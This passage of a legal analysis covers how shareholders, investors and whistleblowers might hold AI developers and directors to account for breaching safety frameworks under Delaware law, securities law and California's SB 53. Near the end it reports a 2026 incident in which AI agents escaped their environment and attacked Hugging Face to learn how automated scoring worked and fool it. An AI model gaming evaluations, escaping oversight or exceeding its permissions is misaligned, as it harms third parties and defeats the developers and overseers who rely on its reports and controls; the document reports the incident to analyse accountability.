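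Judges expect boards to oversee "mission critical" risks most closely, meaning those central to the business, especially if the government also regulates them. Catastrophic risk is a strong candidate for this category at a company that does little except build powerful AI models. No court has decided whether it qualifies, and Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* cautions that Delaware judges have not automatically extended the category from physical dangers to software.

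A developer's own publications could help a plaintiff. In the McDonald's case, the judge treated the company's policies and publicity about respectful workplaces as evidence that harassment was a central risk. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework and calls safety its mission has created similar evidence. Even a vague promise to manage catastrophic risk shows that the company considered the risk important.

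### Why most claims fail

The investment firm B. Riley Financial put hundreds of millions of dollars into a 2023 buyout of Franchise Group, a company led by a friend of B. Riley's founder. Months later, prosecutors and regulators exposed a fraud at another company, in which the friend was implicated. B. Riley wrote off about $490 million, and a shareholder accused its directors of ignoring the warning signs.

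In *Marchner v. Riley* (2026), the judge, Lori Will, dismissed the suit. Three of the nine directors did not dispute that they lacked independence, so the shareholder needed to disqualify only two more, but he couldn't, for reasons that would also matter in a case about AI.

B. Riley had a working system of oversight, including an audit committee that met regularly, outside auditors and outside lawyers. An auditor had found weaknesses in the company's controls, but those weaknesses didn't mean that it had no oversight system. An AI developer with an active safety committee could make the same argument. The existence of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, would probably defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system, even if the committee missed something important.

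The shareholder also argued that directors "should have" noticed problems, but Will required facts showing that they actually knew of misconduct and consciously failed to act. The supposed warnings, such as falling profit forecasts and downgraded debt, were signs of a bad investment rather than lawbreaking at B. Riley. When evidence of possible crime emerged, the board had two law firms investigate whether the company was involved, which made bad faith even harder to infer.

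Directors can therefore defend themselves easily. They only have to make a genuine attempt to respond to a warning, even if the response is slow or isn't the best one.

### What the Meta case settled

In July 2025, shareholders took one claim of this kind to trial against Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors and officers. They accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations at Facebook, including those in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They also alleged that the company overpaid in an FTC settlement to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

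The Facebook shareholders had an unusually firm legal basis because they could point to a specific legal duty and a regulator's finding that the company had broken it. Facebook had agreed with the FTC in 2012 to get users' permission before sharing their data, and in 2019 the agency fined it $5 billion for violating that agreement (Insurance Journal, 2025). SB 53 could provide the legal duty in a case about AI, but no regulator has yet found that a developer broke its framework.

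The defendants settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg took the stand. The court approved the $190 million deal in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Insurers are paying the money to Meta. The settlement is less than 3% of the $7 billion or more that the shareholders originally sought. Meta also promised stronger privacy monitoring and better protection for employees who report problems.

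Because the trial ended early, the judge never decided how much oversight the directors owed, and DLA Piper (2025) concluded that the limits of their liability remained unsettled. The case does show that the threat of testimony can produce a large payment without a verdict. The litigation still lasted more than seven years and involved 37 depositions (interviews under oath) and over nine million pages of documents, according to the *Case Study* by Scott+Scott, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

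The Blue Bell case has since become the first of its kind to complete a trial. A company executive testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria in 2011, but that its then chief executive stopped further testing and let the products go on sale (*Bloomberg Law's Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a victory for the directors as highly probable. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

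### How SB 53 changes the argument

Delaware law lets directors take business risks without owing damages just because those risks turn out badly, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' networks in 2020, shareholders accused the company's directors of neglecting cybersecurity. The judge agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for a software company but dismissed the claim, partly because SolarWinds had not violated any law.

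A voluntary safety framework is company policy. Directors who let their company skip a test that only its own policy requires may be making a terrible business decision, but they aren't necessarily tolerating a breach of law. A shareholder who sued over such a lapse would probably lose for the same reason SolarWinds' shareholders did.

But if the developer's official SB 53 framework requires the test, skipping it violates California law, even though the company wrote the requirement itself. Directors of a Delaware company can't ignore the laws of other states. So if they know about the violation and consciously do nothing, their conduct fits the second kind of oversight claim.

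The first kind of claim also becomes stronger. A board with no way of learning whether the company follows its framework is failing to monitor legal compliance as well as product quality. Most of the claims that have survived since 2019 involved regulated risks like this. In September 2025, for example, a judge let a suit proceed against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent over their oversight of compliance with federal drug rules, as Bonadurer reported in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

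SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to remain ignorant. Like Illinois's law, it requires companies to send anonymous reports from safety staff to directors every quarter.

Another theory covers directors who break the law on purpose. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira 2025) calls this a business-plan claim, because the directors have approved a plan to profit by evading regulation. Suppose a board calculates that skipping a safeguard to launch a month early would earn $500 million, and that the SB 53 penalty would be at most $1 million. If the directors approve the launch on that basis, Delaware law treats their decision as disloyal, however small the fine, because they knowingly chose to break the law for profit.

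### Objections

A violation of SB 53 does not prove that any director acted in bad faith. The Stanford post, which makes a similar argument about self-improving AI systems, recommends treating SB 53 as "one factor" in a detailed account of what directors knew. It points out that a board whose lawyers never mentioned the law is in a different position from one that ignored their advice about it.

Vague frameworks create a bigger problem for plaintiffs. According to Shapira, judges consider how clear a legal obligation was when they decide whether directors knowingly disregarded it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had a plausible, if weaker, reading of its safeguards. Directors who accepted that reading on the advice of lawyers or safety staff would have a good defense, because Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and experts. They would probably not be liable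 even if a court later rejected that reading and found that the company had violated SB 53.

The argument also doesn't reach promises that appear only in a voluntary policy, which is where Anthropic and OpenAI keep their more detailed ones.

A derivative suit compensates the company, so shareholders have to show that the company was harmed. A $1 million penalty would hardly justify years of litigation. In a case about Walgreens, the judge considered billing errors involving a single product too minor for a board's attention. A serious AI accident that led to lawsuits and lost customers would be a more substantial loss, but a dangerous release that happened to cause no harm might leave shareholders with nothing to recover.

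Given these objections, the argument is strongest where a framework contains a specific rule, the company clearly broke it, and the directors knew. The objections matter less for a claim that the board had no reporting system, because that claim does not depend on what any particular promise means.

### What silent minutes prove

Shareholders need specific facts to start a derivative suit, but they can't demand testimony until the suit is under way. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law partly solves this problem by letting them inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing.

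If nobody recorded who approved a release or what they knew, a shareholder may be unable to show that directors ignored a warning. But missing records can support a claim that no oversight existed. In the Blue Bell case, board minutes contained no sign that managers had told the directors about alarming food-safety reports, and the court inferred that the directors had never discussed them. The Boeing judge went further, reasoning that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist" (quoted in Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, 2021).

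A missing record helps directors only if they can prove in some other way that they had a reporting system, and otherwise it hurts them. B. Riley's directors benefited from minutes that documented the investigations they had ordered. Law firms now advise boards to keep similar records on AI. MoFo's *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement* recommends minutes showing that directors discussed problems, asked questions and directed action.

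Destroying records is much riskier than never creating them. In the Meta case, the judge sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, the company's former chief operating officer, for deleting emails and made her defenses harder to prove.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to corporate records. The amended section 220 limits most inspections to a list of formal documents, including board and committee minutes, materials directors received in connection with board actions, and director independence questionnaires. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity". They can generally get other records, such as emails, only if they show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent.

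The change probably barely weakens claims that a board had no reporting system, because minutes are the main evidence for those. It does more to protect officers, whose knowledge is more likely to appear in emails and chat messages. It may also protect a board that received a warning and took no action, because the company could argue that the warning was not connected to any board action and so falls outside the list.

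### One breach, with and without a warning

Suppose a developer's official framework under SB 53 contains the rule "We will not release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y." In March, staff discover that a new model has crossed the threshold. The safeguard isn't ready, but managers release the model in April. Criminals misuse it, and the company loses $200 million in settlements and canceled contracts.

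The board may never have received a report. If it had a safety committee that met every quarter, and managers hid the test results, the directors are probably not liable, because a single failure of their system isn't bad faith. The officer who hid the results could be liable. But if nobody had the job of telling the board, and two years of minutes never mention the framework, the case resembles Blue Bell. A vague decision path makes the directors' position worse here, because they never gave anyone that job.

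In another version, the same board received a two-page report before the release and did nothing. If the report mentioned only that the model had crossed the threshold, the directors could say they expected managers to add the safeguard, since crossing the threshold did not violate the framework. If it also warned that the safeguard wasn't ready and that managers planned to release the model anyway, a shareholder would have about as strong an oversight claim as possible, based on a specific rule, a dated warning and the board's failure to respond.

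The directors could have protected themselves with little effort. If they had asked their lawyers whether the framework required the safeguard, received a plausible "no", and recorded the discussion, they would probably have avoided liability. If they had instead approved the release to beat a competitor, knowing it broke the rule, they would face a business-plan claim.

If the framework promised "appropriate safeguards" instead of setting that rule, directors who received the same report and stayed silent could say they trusted managers to decide what was appropriate. The looser promise would greatly weaken the claim that they ignored a violation, but it wouldn't help a board that had no reporting system.

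Delaware doesn't let a company reimburse directors for damages they owe to it, so directors who lose an oversight suit may need another source of money. Insurers usually pay for settlements, but Blue Bell's directors went to trial without directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026).

### Who could sue

According to the Stanford post, almost all leading AI developers are incorporated in Delaware, but Microsoft and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, are exceptions.

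| Company | Incorporated in | Minimum stake for an oversight suit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware | Probably none |
| Anthropic PBC | Delaware | Probably none |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Delaware | None |
| Microsoft | Washington | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Texas | Up to 3%, if its governing documents set a minimum |

In general, the shareholder must also have owned stock when the alleged wrongdoing happened. Anthropic priced its initial public offering in November 2026, according to the news list on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. People who first bought shares in that offering generally can't bring a derivative suit over earlier failures.

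OpenAI has fewer likely plaintiffs. Its two largest shareholders, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, are unlikely to sue because the foundation appoints the company's board and Microsoft is a business partner. An employee or outside investor with stock may have more reason to sue, but less money for a long case.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Delaware requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so it gives the public no right to sue over unsafe models. At a private company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue. At the $730 billion valuation reported for OpenAI earlier in 2026, that stake would be worth $14.6 billion. At a listed company, they need 2% of the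 shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so about 24,100 shares would be enough at Anthropic's offering price.

Even a shareholder with enough stock would have trouble proving that directors breached the balancing duty. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a sensible person could approve. The duty mainly protects directors who choose caution, because they can justify delaying a profitable model by citing the public benefit. The minimum stake probably doesn't apply to an oversight claim, which enforces the separate duty of loyalty, but no court seems to have decided this.

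Alphabet's shareholders don't face that uncertainty, but they may find it harder to show that AI safety is central to such a varied business. In a 2021 case, a judge found that illegal cigarette shipments were too small a part of FedEx's business to be mission critical. But Alphabet uses its AI models across many products, so its directors couldn't easily dismiss a major safety failure as a minor problem in one division.

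Microsoft's shareholders would sue under Washington law. Washington's Supreme Court has followed Delaware's rule on when shareholders can sue without first asking the board to act, so the arguments would probably be similar to those in a Delaware case.

xAI's position is quite different. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets many large companies require derivative plaintiffs to hold up to 3% of their shares, and Tesla, another company led by Musk, adopted that maximum. If SpaceX did the same, the required stake would be worth $37.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation used in its merger with xAI. For companies covered by the law, plaintiffs must also prove something worse than carelessness, such as fraud or a "knowing violation of law". A deliberate breach of an SB 53 framework could meet that test, but only a few very rich shareholders might be able to bring the case.

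## Can investors sue over statements about safety?

Investors who lose money can sue a company that misled them about safety, and some of those suits are much easier to win if the company is listed on a stock market. These securities suits concern what the company told people who bought its shares, whereas oversight suits concern what directors did inside the company. A developer can therefore break its safety framework without owing investors anything, and it can mislead investors even while following the framework. No court appears to have ruled on an investor's claim over an AI safety framework.

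### What a listing changes

Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, including a prospectus that tells buyers about the business and its risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that they needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them or was careless.

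If a registration statement is materially false, investors can sue the company, its directors, the banks that handled the sale, and everyone who signed the statement. The signers must include the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer and a majority of the board. The company has almost no defense, but directors and officers have a due diligence defense if they can prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true.

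In Escott v. BarChris Construction (1968), a case about a bankrupt builder of bowling alleys, a federal judge held that directors cannot defend themselves by saying they took a manager's word, even though one of them had joined the board only about a month before the offering. A director of an AI developer who signs a prospectus that describes safety tests would be wise to ask for the results and keep a record of doing so, because the director has the burden of proof.

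Suppose an investor buys 1,000 shares at an offering price of $80, and the price falls to $60 after news that the company never ran tests described in its prospectus. The investor can claim $20,000. If the defendants prove that $12 of the $20 fall came from a general drop in technology shares, the investor gets $8,000. Investors must also show that their own shares came from the registered offering, as the US Supreme Court held in Slack Technologies v. Pirani (2023). This is hard once employees and early backers sell older shares on the same market.

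For statements outside a registration statement, investors usually have to sue for fraud, which requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. They must state facts that strongly suggest scienter before they can demand the company's internal documents. Courts usually look for an individual whose knowledge they can attribute to the company, so leaving the decision-maker unnamed can protect the company as well as its executives. In extreme cases, a plaintiff does not have to identify that individual. A federal appeals court gave the example of a carmaker that announces sales of a million vehicles after selling none, because somebody senior must have known the claim was false.

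| Company | Status in early December 2026 | Main claims open to investors |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Sold shares to the public in June | Section 11 for the offering, fraud for other statements |
| Anthropic | Priced its offering in November | Section 11 for the offering, fraud for other statements |
| OpenAI | Confidential draft filed by June; no listing reported | Fraud, including in private share sales |
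| Alphabet and Microsoft | Long listed | Fraud, plus section 11 for any new registered offering |

The June dates for SpaceX and OpenAI come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 and OpenAI's statement of June 8. SpaceX's investors may face another obstacle because, since September 2025, the SEC has let companies go public with rules that send investors' claims to private arbitration instead of court. Delaware seems to forbid such rules for companies incorporated there, but SpaceX is incorporated in Texas.

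### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and amended it twice in November. It includes 90 pages on risk and mentions an "existential risk to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Nine of its risk factors concern safety, and six of those concern AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself (Huxiu, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*, 2026). Anthropic also warned that its views on safety could provoke a political backlash (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

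Anthropic told investors that it would manage these risks through its Responsible Scaling Policy and safety roadmap. An investor would have little basis to sue over a missed roadmap goal, because those goals are not firm commitments. But an investor could have grounds to sue if the company falsely stated in the prospectus that a safeguard was already in place.

Commentators disagreed about how frank Anthropic should be in its S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that any wording carries legal risk. If Anthropic describes the danger bluntly, it concedes to plaintiffs' lawyers that its product may be catastrophically dangerous, but a milder description may conflict with public remarks by its head of alignment science.

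Under section 11, a company takes a greater legal risk by describing a danger mildly. If it describes the danger clearly, investors can't easily claim that it misled them. Securities law therefore encourages companies to say more about their risks, while SB 53 gives them a reason to promise less about their safeguards. A company could respond to both incentives by disclosing many dangers and making few commitments.

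### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The safety statement in the filing that is easiest to check concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they did, or would have, in two years without much help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of that speedup.

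Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in a private version it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

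According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

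Anthropic's statements to investors changed over the same days. On November 2 it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6 Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) On November 9 Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

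Nobody appears to have alleged that Anthropic misled investors about this, and these facts do not show that it did. The August risk report was a separate publication, not part of the registration statement. METR's own estimate for October was about two, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its team, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, which was after Anthropic had updated its wording. The people who sign a registration statement can be liable if it is out of date, so they have a strong reason to want updates like this one.

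A company's judgment about whether it has reached a threshold is often an opinion, and the law treats opinions more leniently than statements of fact. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached it. For example, a developer might write in its prospectus, "We believe none of our models has reached our bioweapons threshold," without having tested its latest model. The belief might be sincere, but the statement could still mislead investors, who would reasonably assume that it rested on a test.

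### Aspirations and facts

The main obstacle for investors is that courts treat most corporate promises about good conduct as puffery. In consumer cases, some courts let a jury decide whether a statement is puffery, but in securities cases judges often decide it before trial.

Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after an investigation found he had broken the company's code of conduct, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports. Investors argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code while Hurd was violating it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard (2017), because a code of conduct expresses aspirations and doesn't imply that everyone follows it. The court also noted that SEC rules effectively require companies to publish such codes, and it did not want to turn every violation into securities fraud.

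Investors in the health insurer Cigna lost a similar case, Singh v. Cigna (2019). The government had barred the company from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures to comply with the rules, but another appeals court ruled that this statement was too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

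An AI developer could likewise argue that its safety framework describes what the company hopes to do, and that SB 53 required the company to publish it. The second argument is weaker for a framework than for a code of conduct, because SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks. Investors therefore have more reason to assume that they do.

Investors are more likely to succeed when a company has said something specific about the present or the past. The coal producer Massey Energy told investors that safety was its first priority and published figures for its injury rate. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and investors alleged that the figures were false. A judge allowed the case to continue, and the parties later settled for $265 million. An AI company's claim that "we ran every test in our framework before releasing this model" is similar,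 because a plaintiff can compare it with the company's records.

The SEC can also sue, and for some violations it needs to prove only carelessness. In 2022 it accused Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, of misleading investors about the safety of the 737 Max after its crashes. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

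### SEC v. SolarWinds

The closest precedent for a safety framework is the "Security Statement" on the website of SolarWinds, a company that sold software for managing computer networks. The statement was written mainly for customers and described specific practices, such as enforcing strong passwords and giving employees only the access they needed for their jobs. Timothy Brown, the company's head of security, had approved it.

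In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its software updates. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The company's share price fell by about a quarter in two days.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, but not the chief executive. It alleged that the company routinely gave employees far too much access and tolerated passwords such as "solarwinds123". It also cited a 2018 presentation in which Brown warned that the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state".

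In July 2024, federal judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He treated the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts about its commitment to security as puffery. He also found its formal risk warnings adequate and rejected the SEC's attempt to apply a law on accounting controls to cybersecurity. But he allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to proceed against both SolarWinds and Brown. The statement was specific, and the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement's claims about passwords and access were false and that Brown knew about the problems. He allowed these claims even though SolarWinds had written the page for customers, because investors could read it too.

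The case never went to trial. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped it without any payment, and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The 2024 ruling therefore establishes only that the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, and other courts don't have to follow it.

SolarWinds had already agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a suit by investors. Earlier that year, the judge had dismissed the fraud claim against the former chief executive but not the one against Brown. Because Brown publicly represented the company on security, investors could more easily argue that he knew its public claims were wrong.

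An AI developer's framework, system cards and launch posts are at least as public as that page. If a developer falsely wrote that it monitored all internal use of a model, investors could rely on the SolarWinds ruling even if the statement never appeared in an SEC filing. The ruling would help them much less if the developer had promised only "appropriate" monitoring.

### Does a signature supply the missing name?

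Investors can sue the people who signed a company's registration statement, even if the company's safety framework names nobody. But the signers vouched for a document, and they may not be the people who decided to release a model. The chief financial officer, for example, must sign but may have no say over releases. The head of safety may have a great deal of say without ever signing.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make release decisions together. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as both chief executive and a director, so section 11 covers him in both roles. The law doesn't require the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, to sign the registration statement, so section 11 would cover him only if he signed anyway or had another role it includes, such as a seat on the board.

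Once a company is listed, its chief executive and chief financial officer must also certify each quarterly and annual report. They confirm that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's system for getting important information to the people who prepare its reports. This makes it harder for a chief executive to avoid hearing about safety problems. But it doesn't make either officer liable for a bad model release that the company described accurately, and the company is free to say little about its safety framework in these reports.

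Executives who must certify a report often ask their subordinates to sign internal certifications first. According to the SEC, Brown signed several of these about SolarWinds' security controls. If AI developers adopt the same practice for safety, a lawsuit could reveal who inside the company confirmed that the developer had followed its framework, even if the framework names no one.

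## How would a breach come to light?

Breaking a safety framework has legal consequences only if someone outside the company finds out. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other states sent to OpenAI in August.

Most breaches would have no such victim. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, only its own staff may know. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That overstates the labs' control when the incident is an attack on another company, but it is close to the truth for a skipped test.

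### What published reports leave out

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had explained in the model's system card how it interpreted the disputed safeguards. If OpenAI had been less candid, the group might have had no evidence for its challenge.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose some information in transparency reports, including the role of outside evaluators. But a developer has to publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), so OpenAI didn't have to publish a report on it.

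Developers can also redact what they publish for a few permitted reasons, such as to protect trade secrets or security. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails would help attackers. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't require an official to approve redactions in advance, and developers must describe and justify them only as far as the need for secrecy permits.

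Suppose a published framework reads, "We will not release a model that scores above [redacted] on our virus-design test unless [redacted] is in place." A reader learns that a rule exists, but can't tell how strict it is, whether a new model exceeded the threshold, or whether the safeguard was in place at release.

Protecting executives from blame is not a permitted reason for redaction, so a developer would struggle to justify blacking out which office approved a release. But it can leave that information out, because SB 53 doesn't require it.

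A trusted outsider who has read the unredacted document can tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR did this when it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about AI-accelerated research. After the Hugging Face breach, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. That assurance covered only their own report. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the incident, the Deccan Chronicle reported.

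### Reports that only the state sees

The summaries that developers regularly send to California's Office of Emergency Services cover risks from models in internal use, so they could reveal problems that a release report would miss. Legislators planned to make these risk assessments public, but made them confidential in the September 2025 amendments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

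Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report containing only anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Incidents that fall below the reporting threshold, as a state official said the Hugging Face breach did, may not appear at all.

SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports to other state agencies but doesn't require it to, and has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries. So the attorney general, the only official who can sue for a penalty, may never see a document that points to a breach.

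### Which employees does SB 53 protect?

Employees are better placed than anyone else to notice a skipped test. SB 53 gives its own protection to "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who fits this definition. It could be everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.

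A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no violation of law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the violation or danger exists, but doesn't have to be right. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations.

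| Who reports | A violation of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected under general California law | Not protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected | Generally not protected |

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

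An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a judge can order temporary relief while the case continues. Suppose a developer fires a researcher a month after she reports a skipped test. She must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees.

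It is less clear how much else a whistleblower could recover. Tech Policy Press criticizes SB 53 for omitting compensatory and punitive damages, while the Institute for Law & AI expects a successful whistleblower could get damages. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, so a court may have to decide. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

### Did late amendments leave most staff out?

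Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected any whistleblower who was an employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Legislators narrowed that definition between September 2 and 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which estimated that the final wording excluded thousands of people. The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees and contractors. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough to report.

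Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that if too many people qualified for the protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies. Gandhi said the sponsors wanted to protect the public but also took the companies' fears about trade secrets seriously. Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the reasons for the late changes.

The critics are right that the law doesn't protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behavior, and that most staff can't safely report a catastrophic danger unless it involves a legal violation. But the law does protect some workers who speak up before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press describes it as protecting them only afterward. Covered employees can report a danger, and any employee can report that a developer isn't following its official framework.

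That protection is weaker when the promise is vague or voluntary. To qualify, an engineer who finds a missing safeguard needs reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law. If the framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards, approved by unnamed people, the engineer may not know whether the gap is a violation or an authorized exception. If the promise appears only in a voluntary policy, breaking it may not violate any law.

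Limits on who can receive disclosures also matter. By early October 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It reportedly did so after finding disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research and one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had shared nothing confidential and warned that the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

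Whoever is right, SB 53 would not have protected a disclosure to Greenblatt, because Redwood is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. The law could still protect the researchers if they also raised qualifying concerns with managers and OpenAI fired them for that.

### Outside evaluators see what the company shows them

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Greenblatt to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published a 91-page analysis. Forlini reports that the agents had already found a way to generate test answers, and attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. The investigation corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked to steal the answers.

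But OpenAI limited the investigators to events from June 26 to July 13, and the roughly 1,300 transcripts they received focused on the final week, so they could not fully investigate the agents' first escapes in May or the aftermath of the attack. Other researchers, working without OpenAI's help, found nearly 20,000 posts by its agents on an abandoned German website, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026).

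Evaluators also depend on companies for future access, and SB 53 doesn't protect them from retaliation. Illinois will give its auditors a legal right to see unredacted documents, but not until 2028.

### What Congress asked OpenAI

On August 10, 2026, dozens of House members, led by Democrat Greg Casar, sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions about the breach and asked it to publish the relevant logs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). They asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, "at what capability level, on what date, and by whom", and whether the required safeguards had been in place before the test.

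In its August 31 reply, OpenAI described its work on automated shutdown systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), but withheld the logs and pointed to reports that were already public. Rep. Greg Casar responded two days later with *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), which lists unanswered questions, including who had classified the models and how often models had reached the internet without permission. According to his office, Anthropic, which received a similar letter about its own security lapses, also failed to answer most of the questions fully.

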